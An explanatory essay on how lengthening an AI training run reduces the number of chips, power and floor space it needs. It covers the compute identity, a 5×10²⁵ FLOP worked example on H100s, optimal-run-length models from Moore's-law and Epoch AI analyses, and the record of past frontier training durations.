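# Trading training time against cluster size: how far a longer run can shrink an AI facility

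## Chips, time and power in a training run

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run it on a cluster of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), inside a data center. The model and its training data determine how much arithmetic the run needs, and the number of chips determines how long it takes. If a large cluster finishes in three months, a cluster one eighth the size needs about two years. The smaller cluster fits into a smaller building with a smaller power connection. That could suit an organization that cannot get enough electricity or chips, or one that wants to stay below a legal threshold on the size of a facility. But during a longer run, chips age and break, better chips and training methods appear, and rivals release their own models.

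A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from batches of text, which software first splits into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. At each step, the chips compute the model's predictions for a new batch (the forward pass), calculate how changing each parameter would change the error (the backward pass), and adjust all the parameters slightly.

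*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of one such run, illustrates how extra chips affect this cycle. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta scheduled about 1.2 million steps for it. One stage used 8,192 chips and another used 16,384, both with a batch of about 16 million tokens. Going by the speeds in the paper, a step took roughly 12 seconds on the smaller cluster and 6 on the larger one. A longer run on fewer chips goes through the same steps more slowly and in principle produces the same model.

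### The compute identity

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run's compute budget is the total number of FLOP it takes, and FLOP/s is the number that a chip does per second. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the budget:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, however long the run lasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. For a budget of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, Meta's calculations pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 4.0×10²⁵ FLOP for that pair.

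Time comes in on the supply side, where the budget is a product of four quantities:

C = N × p × u × T

Here N is the number of chips, p the peak FLOP/s of one chip, u the share of that peak used to train the model, and T the training time. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the identity to estimate training compute that developers have not published. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125×10¹² FLOP/s. With an assumed u of 30%, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. The total is the same whether 25 chips run for 100 days or 100 chips run for 25 days.

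N × T is the number of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Once p and u are known, the budget fixes the number of chip-hours, so halving the number of chips doubles the training time.

The share u is called model FLOP utilization (MFU), or simply utilization. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the cluster's peak rate. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3.

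Utilization leaves out the time when a cluster is stopped. Training chips work in lockstep, so one faulty GPU can halt the whole job. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and the chips must repeat any work done since then. Goodput accounts for these losses. It is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, which includes stops, repeated work and slow periods.

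Developers define goodput slightly differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines it as the share of clock time spent on training steps kept in the final model, and reports 77.0% for a 21.9-day run. After each restart, the Beam cluster took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal utilization, and the developers included this slowdown in average MFU instead of goodput. Either choice works as long as the slowdown isn't counted in both.

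The calendar length of a run is T divided by goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. As a rough check, Llama 3's 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP would take about 66 days on 16,384 chips at 41% utilization. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, which raises the estimate to at most 73 days. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, puts the real run at 90 days. One stage of the run used only 8,192 chips, which probably explains much of the gap.

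### A run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP

For example, training a model of 450 billion parameters on 18.5 trillion tokens would take 5×10²⁵ FLOP. That is somewhat more than Llama 3 took and about half of the 10²⁶ that Ostrovsky gives for recent leading models in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

The chip is Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022. NVIDIA lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979×10¹² FLOP/s, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros ("sparsity") that training runs generally do not use. Half of it, 989×10¹², is the usable peak. At 40% utilization:

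5×10²⁵ ÷ (989×10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 1.26×10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 35 million chip-hours

Three months contain about 2,190 hours, so a three-month run needs about 16,000 chips. A run of 24 months needs about 2,000.

The estimate of 35 million chip-hours rises to 47 million at 30% utilization and falls to 28 million at 50%. The number format matters more, because chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, at some loss of precision. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report tests of Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100s, with utilization of about 54% in 16-bit and 43% in 8-bit. At those rates the example would take 26 million chip-hours in 16-bit and 16 million in 8-bit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the example errs on the side of too many chips.

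The 35 million chip-hours, however, are for a run that never stops. Lower goodput increases the time or the number of chips needed. At 90% goodput, 4,000 chips need 13.3 months instead of 12, and at Beam's 77% they need 15.6. To finish in 12 months at 77%, an operator needs about 5,200 chips.

### Power per chip

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the site has to supply much more than that per chip. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Switches and management machines outside the servers add about 14%. The IT power is the total for all of this equipment.

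In its database entry *Colossus 1*, Epoch AI estimates 139 megawatts of IT power for the first 100,000 H100s at the Memphis data center that xAI built. That is 1.39 kilowatts per chip, close to the prediction from the server figures.

To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others, which gives a peak demand for the whole site of 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts per H100. EPRI uses about 1.5 kilowatts. The table uses 1.39 kilowatts for IT power and the factor of 1.4 for the site, since a small operator is unlikely to match the cooling efficiency of Google or Amazon.

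| Length of run | H100s, or H100-equivalents | IT power, H100s | Whole site, H100s | IT power, newer chips | Whole site, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16,000 | 22 MW | 31 MW | 14 MW | 20 MW |
| 6 months | 8,000 | 11 MW | 16 MW | 7.0 MW | 9.8 MW |
| 12 months | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | 7.8 MW | 3.5 MW | 4.9 MW |
| 24 months | 2,000 | 2.8 MW | 3.9 MW | 1.8 MW | 2.5 MW |

The columns for newer chips are based on Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which covers a Meta data center in Ohio that probably runs on Nvidia's B300. It lists 536,000 H100-equivalents and 471 megawatts of IT power, or 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which covers a second site in Memphis, lists 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Switching to the newer chip generation therefore cuts the power needed for the same work by more than a third, without changing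 the length of the run.

Computing capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a site's peak 8-bit rate by that of one H100, 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second. NVIDIA's inflated 16-bit figure is the same number, so the two are easy to confuse. The example uses 16-bit arithmetic, so the newer columns hold only if the newer chips also run 16-bit operations at half their 8-bit speed and reach 40% utilization. The power figures are estimates too. Epoch AI derives many of them from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects a given figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

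Newer chips each use more power than an H100, but they save electricity because they do more computation per watt. When xAI added 30,000 B200 chips to Colossus 1 in July 2025, computing capacity rose by 76,000 H100-equivalents and IT power by 62 megawatts. So each B200 provides the capacity of about 2.5 H100s and uses about 2.1 kilowatts. About 800 B200s would be enough for the 24-month run.

### What a longer run shrinks

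A longer run needs fewer chips working at once, so the operator buys fewer of them. Peak power and the size of the cooling plant fall with the number of chips, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Sudden changes in demand also shrink. When Meta's 16,384 chips paused together, for instance to write a checkpoint, the data center's draw could swing by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the local grid.

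Floor space also shrinks in proportion to the length of the run. Meta put 16 H100s in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a fridge, so the three-month run would fill 1,000 racks and the 24-month run 125. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system packs 72 chips into one rack. At that density, the 24-month run would fit into about 11 racks of B200s. Those racks would still need over 2 megawatts with cooling, so the site's power connection would be a better sign of it than its floor area.

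Longer runs have already held down the power needed to train the largest models. EPRI expresses this relationship in growth rates. If training compute grows fourfold each year while runs lengthen by 26% and chips become 40% more efficient, power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year.

The total work is the same in all four rows of the table: 35 million chip-hours and roughly the same energy, about 49 gigawatt-hours for the IT equipment if it draws full power throughout, or 68 with cooling. As a check, Patel and Nishball's estimate of 8.8 joules per token for Llama 3 405B, cooling included, scales to 50 gigawatt-hours for the 450-billion-parameter model and its 18.5 trillion tokens. Their higher utilization of 54% accounts for nearly all of the difference from 68 gigawatt-hours. Small clusters can save a little energy. In the same tests, 8-bit training of a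 70-billion-parameter model took about 10% more energy per token on 2,048 chips than on 64.

The operator of a small site also still needs all 18.5 trillion tokens of data. The model and its working data still have to fit into the combined memory of the chips, which sets a minimum cluster size however long the run lasts.

### Two actors with different aims

Whether a longer run is worth it depends on what the operator wants, and two cases need separate treatment.

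The racing developer wants the strongest possible model by a certain date. Its compute budget is open-ended, but the deadline limits T. More chips mean a bigger budget and a better model, so a small cluster is a disadvantage. EPRI notes that companies such as Google and Meta reportedly felt great urgency to keep up with OpenAI, and that leading labs were releasing new models every couple of months. A very long run may also be overtaken by a rival's run that starts later with better chips and methods. This risk limits how long a run is worth making, and that limit is called the optimal run length. If runs stop getting longer, the racing developer can build even larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute.

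The fixed-capability actor wants to use a small site to train a model with a particular capability, perhaps to match a model that already exists. It can still meet this goal if a rival builds a stronger model in the meantime. It can therefore train for longer, and each doubling of the training time T halves the number of chips N it needs.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, illustrates how far such a target can fall behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. By late 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could have done about 70 runs of that size in the same period. One seventieth of the site could therefore repeat GPT-4's training in the original time, and a quarter of that, or 1/280 of the site, could do it in a little over a year.

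Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with around 10% of the compute of Llama 3 405B, and V3 matched or beat that model on standard tests. EPRI puts the power demand of the V3 run at around 3 megawatts, a level that better methods made possible. An actor seeking a fixed capability may therefore gain more by waiting for such methods than by starting at once and training for two years.

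Both actors need computing power beyond the final run. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models as on the final training of the models they release. The 35 million chip-hours include none of this extra compute. A racing developer cannot avoid it, because nobody has yet trained the model it wants. A fixed-capability actor might avoid most of it by following a published recipe. Without one, it would have to run experiments on the same small cluster, which would delay the start of the two-year run.

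## Mathematical models of when to start and how long to run

Later chips do more work per dollar, and later training methods need less work for the same result, so an operator who plans a long run on a small cluster may gain by waiting before buying anything. The identity that links chips and time omits this gain because it counts every chip-hour equally, whether the operator buys the chips this year or in three years. Two simple models quantify the gain, one for an operator with a fixed job and one for an operator with a fixed deadline. In both, the best run length is 1/g, where g is the rate at which chips and methods improve.

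### A fixed job

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) considers when a scientist with a large calculation should buy a computer. The paper is lighthearted, but its mathematics can be taken seriously. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law.

Suppose a job would take W years on a machine bought today. After a wait of s years, the same money buys a machine that is e^(gs) times as fast, so the run itself takes only W × e^(−gs) years. The job ends at

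finish = s + W × e^(−gs)

Here g is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A doubling every 18 months gives g = 0.46 per year.

One more day of waiting puts off the start by a day. It also makes the machine slightly faster, which shortens a run of length L by g × L days. As long as L is greater than 1/g, the day's wait saves more than a day. The best moment to start comes when the run has shrunk to exactly 1/g. Setting the derivative of the finish time to zero gives the same answer:

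best wait = (1/g) × ln(gW)

finish = (1/g) × (1 + ln(gW))

If W is already below 1/g, the formula returns a negative wait, and the operator should start at once.

Under Moore's law, 1/g is 26 months. For a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine, the best plan is to wait a year, then buy a computer and run it for 26 months, which finishes the job about three months sooner than starting now. Gottbrath and colleagues also calculate the longest wait that does not delay the finish. Waiting 25 months gives an earlier finish for any job that would take more than about 40 months on today's machine.

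The chemist Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, sets up the same equation as a race between two research groups. One starts immediately on the best computer available and never upgrades, while the other waits for a faster one. The group that starts first wins only if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years, the same 26 months. Frenkel concludes that it makes no sense to buy a computer for a calculation that takes several years, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

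### A fixed deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI in a report for Epoch AI. Their developer has a fixed amount of money and a date D by which the model must be ready. It chooses the start date S so as to get the most compute per dollar by the deadline. If H(S) is the price-performance of chips on the start date, in FLOP per second per dollar, the quantity to maximize is

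H(S) × (D − S)

A later start raises H(S) but shortens the run, D − S. If H grows at the rate g, the derivative of H(S) × (D − S) with respect to S is H(S) × [g(D − S) − 1]. The product is largest when this derivative is zero, at D − S = 1/g. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years in the data used, so g was 0.281 per year and the best run lasted 3.55 years.

The two models agree because, in both, waiting a day removes a fraction 1/L of the running time and adds a fraction g to the speed. These effects balance when L = 1/g. The operator can use the gain to finish earlier or to get more compute by a given date. The plan that finishes a fixed job earliest also does the most work by that finishing date. If another start date allowed more work by then, the operator could have used it to finish sooner.

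The fixed deadline suits the racing developer, and the fixed job suits the fixed-capability actor.

A run slightly shorter or longer than the optimum achieves almost as much compute. In the deadline model, a run of length L achieves a share gL × e^(1 − gL) of the maximum possible compute. This share is 82% for a run half as long as the optimum, 74% for one twice as long, and 41% for one three times as long.

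### Better algorithms and rising budgets

While a developer waits for better chips, algorithms also improve and budgets grow, and Sevilla and colleagues added both to their model. For algorithms, they used an estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or g = 0.541. The compute in large training runs had been growing at a rate of 1.31, far faster than price-performance, and they attributed the difference of 1.03 to rising budgets. At that rate, a developer that waits a year could expect to have 2.8 times as much money. The gains from hardware, algorithms and spending multiply, so their growth rates add up, and the best run length is one divided by the sum.

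| What improves during the wait | Combined growth rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budget, with new chips added mid-run | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, with new chips added mid-run | no simple sum | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

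The report's headline estimate, that runs will likely last less than 14 to 15 months, comes from the table's row for hardware and algorithms. The copy of *The longest training run* on the forum mirror GreaterWrong still has 2.52 months where the table has 6.5, because the original calculation used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth of budgets. Epoch AI corrected this in June 2023, but the summary at the top of its own page still gives a figure of less than three months.

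The rows with rising budgets apply to a racing developer, an AI company whose investors give it more money every year. An actor with one small site and a fixed sum to spend can leave those rows out.

### Adding new hardware during the run

A developer doesn't have to keep the chips it started with. It can save a checkpoint, install new chips and resume. With a fixed budget this makes no difference in the model, since there is one best moment to spend the money and a dollar spent at any other time yields less compute by the deadline. With a growing budget it makes a large difference. The developer can spend what it has at the start and turn later income into chips as the money arrives. Its total compute by the deadline is then

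H(S) × I(S) × (D − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (D − u) du

where the integral runs from S to D, I(S) is the money available at the start, and I′(u) is the rate at which new money comes in at time u. The product on the left is the work of the original chips. The integral adds the work of every later purchase, each running from the day of purchase to the deadline. Waiting no longer secures a bigger budget, because the developer will spend the later money on the run in any case. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiate this expression, the budget terms cancel and the best run length goes back to one divided by the growth rate of hardware, or 3.6 years.

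Training methods may be harder to change midway than chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer keeps adding chips but stays with the training recipe it chose at the start. The efficiency of that recipe multiplies the whole expression above. Writing g_H, g_I and g_S for the growth rates of hardware, budget and software (the algorithms), and k for g_H + g_I, the best length L is the solution of

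(1 + g_S/k) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / k²) × (e^(kL) − 1) = 1

There is no formula for L here, but a numerical solution is easy and gives 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and algorithms on a fixed budget because a growing budget supplies much of the compute late in the run. Starting later therefore gives up little of the compute and applies a better recipe to the whole run.

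If the developer could also adopt each new algorithm as it appeared, at no cost, longer runs would be more attractive. For chips bought once on a fixed budget, the best length would be ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S, which at 2022 rates is 2.0 years instead of 1.2.

When *The longest training run* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that companies would simply move their half-trained models to new hardware. One commenter agreed that they could, but argued that the move always wastes something. A new generation of chips changes the amount of memory, the number formats the chips process quickly and the speed of connections between them, and the best shape for a model changes as a result. An old model may use the new chips poorly, or a change made halfway may do lasting harm to the training without anyone noticing at the time. On this view, an operator can keep upgrading a single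 model as long as chips keep their general design, but must discard the model if that design changes radically.

The same discussion cites the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and in 1998 expected to need another five years. Craig Venter founded a company to do the job in two years using shotgun sequencing, a newer technique. The older project switched to the same technique, and the two finished their first drafts at about the same time. The newcomer's better method let it catch up but not pull ahead, because the older project could change its methods midway.

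### The update of 2025

Three years later Epoch AI recalculated the limit with newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.7-fold, and price-performance improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year, so the limit, 1/g, is 8.6 months. The confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the estimate for algorithms ranges from twofold to sixfold a year.

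At these rates, a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline two years away should wait about 15 months before starting. If it started at once and trained for the full two years, it would get 46% as much effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as it would by waiting.

The update leaves out rising budgets, on the grounds that developers can add newly acquired chips to a run with some engineering effort. The equation added in 2026 suggests that this omission matters. Training spending has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With that rate and the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms, the equation gives a best run length of about 6.4 months. Adding chips midway removes the effect of growing budgets only if the developer can also update its algorithms midway, or if algorithms aren't improving. The figure of 8.6 months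 for the racing developer is therefore probably somewhat too high.

### A thousand H100s

The example run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP needs 35 million chip-hours on H100s. An actor with 1,000 H100s, or the money to buy them, would need 4.0 years if it started now and the cluster never stopped, so W = 4.0 in the fixed-job model. The best plan depends on which improvements the actor expects.

| What keeps improving | Best wait | Length of run | Finish |
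|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (3×) and hardware (1.35×) | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Algorithms only | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Hardware only | 0.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Neither | none | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

(One row is off by a tenth of a year because of rounding.) With both trends, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3.9 during the 1.2-year wait, and the price of 1,000 H100s buys 1.45 times as much computing capacity by the end of it. Together, these changes cut the four-year job to less than nine months. If only hardware improves, waiting seven months brings the finish forward by less than a month, so the actor may as well start immediately.

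The row for algorithms alone also describes an actor who has already bought its chips and can't replace them.

The job is the same in all four rows, but the longest sensible run varies from 0.7 to 4.0 years. The limit, 1/g, depends on how fast algorithms and chips are improving, not on the number of chips or the size of the model. If that improvement stopped, whether because of technical difficulty or because governments halted the work, the limit would disappear, and in these models a ten-year run would be as reasonable as a ten-week one.

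Cluster size affects the finishing date surprisingly little. In the fixed-job model, halving the cluster doubles W, which delays the finish by (ln 2)/g, or six months with both trends. An actor with 500 H100s would finish after 2.4 years, compared with 1.9 years for 1,000 H100s, and one with 250 would finish after 2.9 years. If the two smaller actors started at once, they would need 8 and 16 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from letting other people's research reduce the job. With hardware progress alone, each halving adds 2.3 years.

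### Fixed budget or fixed footprint

Price-performance is the right measure for an actor with a fixed budget. An actor with a fixed power connection needs the growth in performance per watt. If chip count is what attracts attention, the actor needs the growth in performance per chip.

Hardware improves at different rates per chip, per watt and per dollar. Nvidia's data center chips doubled their 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), while release prices doubled roughly every 5 years and power consumption every 15. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 2.0 years, and speed per watt about every 1.6. If only hardware improved, the best run length would be 2.9 years for a fixed budget, 2.3 years for fixed power and 2.1 years for a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a slower rate of efficiency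 improvement, about 40% a year, which would make the best run length for fixed power 3.0 years.

Once algorithms improve threefold a year, the choice of hardware rate hardly matters, because all of these rates give a limit between seven and nine months. At a site with enough power for 1,000 H100s and a 40% yearly gain in efficiency, the example run still finishes after 1.9 years with both hardware and algorithmic progress, and after 3.9 years with hardware progress alone.

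The model counts the purchase price of chips but not the electricity needed to run them, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the GreaterWrong copy. The same reader noted that the best run length stays about the same if the electricity needed per operation falls as fast as the price of the chips.

The bigger difference between the two constraints is that an actor short of money can buy chips only once, so it has to wait for better ones, while an actor short of power but not money can start now and replace its chips later. If algorithms stayed the same and chip efficiency rose 40% a year, the second actor would do best to replace all its chips once, after 1.7 years, and would finish after 3.0 years instead of 3.9. It would have to buy two sets of chips and move a half-trained model between them, but it would never be idle. Its main reason to wait is that algorithms improve.

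### Progress in jumps

All of these calculations assume smooth progress, but a buyer can only choose among the chips on sale. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique from 2023, starts from this point. New chips arrive every one to two years, and most training runs are shorter than that. A developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually finds the same chips for sale, so it faces no trade-off between run length and hardware quality.

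Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated this objection and expected their main conclusions to hold under a more realistic pattern of jumps, though the best run length would shift by a few months. Epoch AI repeated this view in the update.

In the fixed-job model, if a known future chip will be f times as good per dollar, waiting for it is worthwhile as long as the wait is shorter than W × (1 − 1/f), where W is the job's length on current chips. Two years of progress at 1.35-fold a year give f = 1.82. An operator with a four-year job should then wait if the new chip is less than 1.8 years away, while one with a three-month job should wait only if it is less than about six weeks away. The critics are right about ordinary training runs, which rarely overlap with a new chip generation, but the other side has a point about runs long enough to shrink a site substantially, which will almost always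 overlap with one.

Jumps also make the growth rate hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. With hardware as the only source of progress, an operator would have calculated a limit of 17 years from the slow period and 17 months from the fast one. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the gap narrows, and the limits are 10.4 and 6.7 months.

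### Uncertain growth rates

The operator has to choose a starting date before it knows how fast things will improve. Sevilla and colleagues left this uncertainty out of their model but expected it to shorten runs, by analogy with portfolio theory, in which an investor unsure of the future avoids tying up capital in long projects. They therefore regard their estimates of run length as too high.

For the actor with 1,000 H100s, misestimating the growth rate changes the wait surprisingly little. If algorithms improve twofold a year, it should wait 1.4 years and will finish after 2.4 years. If they improve sixfold, it should wait 1.0 years and will finish after 1.5 years.

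The greater danger is that progress stops. An actor that waits 1.2 years for improvements that never come will finish after 5.2 years instead of 4.0. If it starts at once and the trends hold, it will finish 2.1 years later than under the best plan. If the only possibilities are that progress stops or that the trends hold, waiting gives the earlier finish on average when the actor puts the chance of continued progress above about 37%.

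An operator that already owns chips can do better than either option by starting training today and abandoning the run if better methods appear. If they arrive on schedule, it restarts after 1.3 years and finishes after 2.3, the same as if it had waited. If they don't arrive, the original run finishes after 4.0 years. This hedge uses electricity, wears out the chips, and keeps the cluster from other work. The portfolio argument is therefore less decisive than it looks, because uncertainty is a reason not to buy chips for a long run but doesn't justify leaving chips idle once the operator has them.

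### Renting instead of buying

A developer that rents its chips can spread the same number of chip-hours over many chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't apply to rentals that take up a small fraction of the available capacity. For such rentals, they see a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on a much larger cluster, because they expect prices to fall. The 2023 critique extends this reasoning to unlimited rentals, where every developer should wait until the last moment and spend its whole budget on an enormous cluster. Developers can't do this in practice because nobody can rent unlimited chips and training can't run in parallel on an unlimited number of them.

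The deadline model also charges the full purchase price of the chips to a single run, although, as the critique points out, a company can use them for something else afterwards or rent them out. This makes a short run on chips bought late look more expensive than it is. Correcting for this favors shorter runs on bigger clusters.

The models also assume that prices fall, but GPU rental prices have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with on-demand capacity sold out. A developer who waited those five months would have paid 38% more per chip-hour. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would have reduced the chip-hours needed by a factor of 1.58 over the same period. The finished model would then still have cost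 about 13% less, provided the developer could find chips to rent.

Renting does not help an actor who wants a small footprint, because it moves the chips to someone else's site and gives the actor a reason to use more of them at once.

### Access to other people's advances

An actor that plans to wait relies on others to do the research and on being able to use the results. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the same assumption in a model that compares a developer on a constant training budget, such as $1,000, with leading developers whose compute grows fivefold a year. The leaders pull ahead at first, but the small developer also benefits from better algorithms and from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year in the model, without funding the development of either.

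An actor may well have only partial access to new hardware and algorithms. US export controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips, and an actor who can't get new ones is in the "algorithms only" row of the example. When a company keeps its methods secret, everyone else is closer to the "hardware only" row. If the actor with 1,000 H100s can follow algorithmic progress at only half the rate, or 1.73-fold a year, its earliest finish moves from 1.9 to 2.6 years.

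A constant delay, by contrast, changes neither the growth rate nor the best run length. If every new method reaches the actor a year late, the job is three times as big, which delays the finish by about nine months.

### Which long runs remain possible

Sevilla and colleagues use a selection argument to explain why the optimal run length matters even if nobody training a model has a fixed deadline. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and the one that releases the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the optimal length. Laboratories that train for much longer or shorter will be outclassed, whether or not anyone calculated an optimum.

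This is a good argument about which AI models will lead the field, but it doesn't predict how long any particular developer will train. In a later comment on the 2023 critique, a member of Epoch AI said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. Neither mathematical model includes the commercial losses from delay, which would push the racing developer toward still shorter runs.

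The models also leave out breakdowns. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 astronomy thesis whose author had built a cluster of cheap computers, cites the 26-month rule and adds two lessons from experience: time spent replacing bad parts cost more than good parts would have, and it was better to keep the number of machines small. Breakdowns are therefore a reason to prefer a small cluster, even though improving chips and methods favor a short run.

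In the discussion of *The longest training run*, a reader asked why Epoch AI had published the analysis. Its authors replied that the results made it less likely that highly capable models "trained for years in secret" would catch the world off guard. This reasoning holds for frontier models, because openly trained models would probably overtake a secret project that trained for three years on a fixed budget.

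The reasoning is weaker for a fixed-capability actor, since the model shows only that it could have finished sooner by waiting. If the actor expects to lose access to new chips and published methods, it gains nothing by waiting and should start at once and run for the full four years.

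## What the record of past training runs shows

The longest runs in the published datasets took about six months, and most of the large ones took around three. No developer is known to have trained a language model on a small cluster for two years or more. The record still shows how developers have chosen between using more chips and training for longer, and sometimes why.

### Runs have been getting longer

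In 2025 Epoch AI measured the trend in training time for frontier language models, which it defines as those in the top five by training compute when they were released. It estimated training times for 38 such models released since 2020 and fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date. Training time grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, the cluster needed for a fixed compute budget shrinks by 29% a year.

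On this trend, frontier runs reach the modelled limit of 8.6 months in May 2027. The interval around that date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, because both the trend and the limit are uncertain.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which seems slightly high. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as EPRI reports, and run duration grows 1.4-fold a year, longer runs account for 23% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. For models in the top ten by compute, EPRI also reports faster growth in duration, about 50% a year since 2018, which raises the share to 28%.

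Epoch AI's draft analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates how much compute the clusters used to train 19 frontier models would each have supplied in a full year. Actual training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, while this one-year ceiling grew only 3.2-fold. At those rates, training compute would reach the ceiling in March 2029. Allowing runs to last three years would delay this only until 2031.

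It is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. None of the ten analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to early December 2026 updates it. If it had held, a frontier model released in December 2026 would have trained for about seven and a half months. But Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, and even its length is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on vague company statements. That would be 102 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000, and EPRI notes that it is unclear how many were running at the time.

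EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly, by 10–20% a year, because of competition. At 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030.

### A test on 95 runs

The 2023 critique of the optimal run length compared the model with developers' actual training runs. It used 95 of the 746 runs in Epoch AI's datasets and excluded the rest for lack of information. Most of the excluded runs had no recorded length. The longest run, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months.

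Of the four limits tested, this run exceeded only the shortest, 5.4 months, which assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing. The other three limits range from 9 months to 3.6 years. The run's staying within them is weak evidence for the model, since many other theories would also predict that nobody trains for three years.

The critics therefore checked whether developers were making the trade-off in the model. A developer who times a run to benefit from better hardware should use recent chips, but the average run used a chip released 2.5 years earlier, which roughly halved the FLOP per dollar. Runs above 10²⁰ FLOP used chips that were three years old on average. In the deadline model, halving the FLOP per dollar is as large a loss as running for 2.7 times the optimal length. Developers who accept the loss from older chips may not be very sensitive to the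 loss from running too long.

The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should have worse hardware, because they had to start earlier. The critics found no such relationship in any year except 2016, for which they had only four runs. This is weaker evidence against the model than the age of the chips, because most runs are too short to overlap with a new chip generation.

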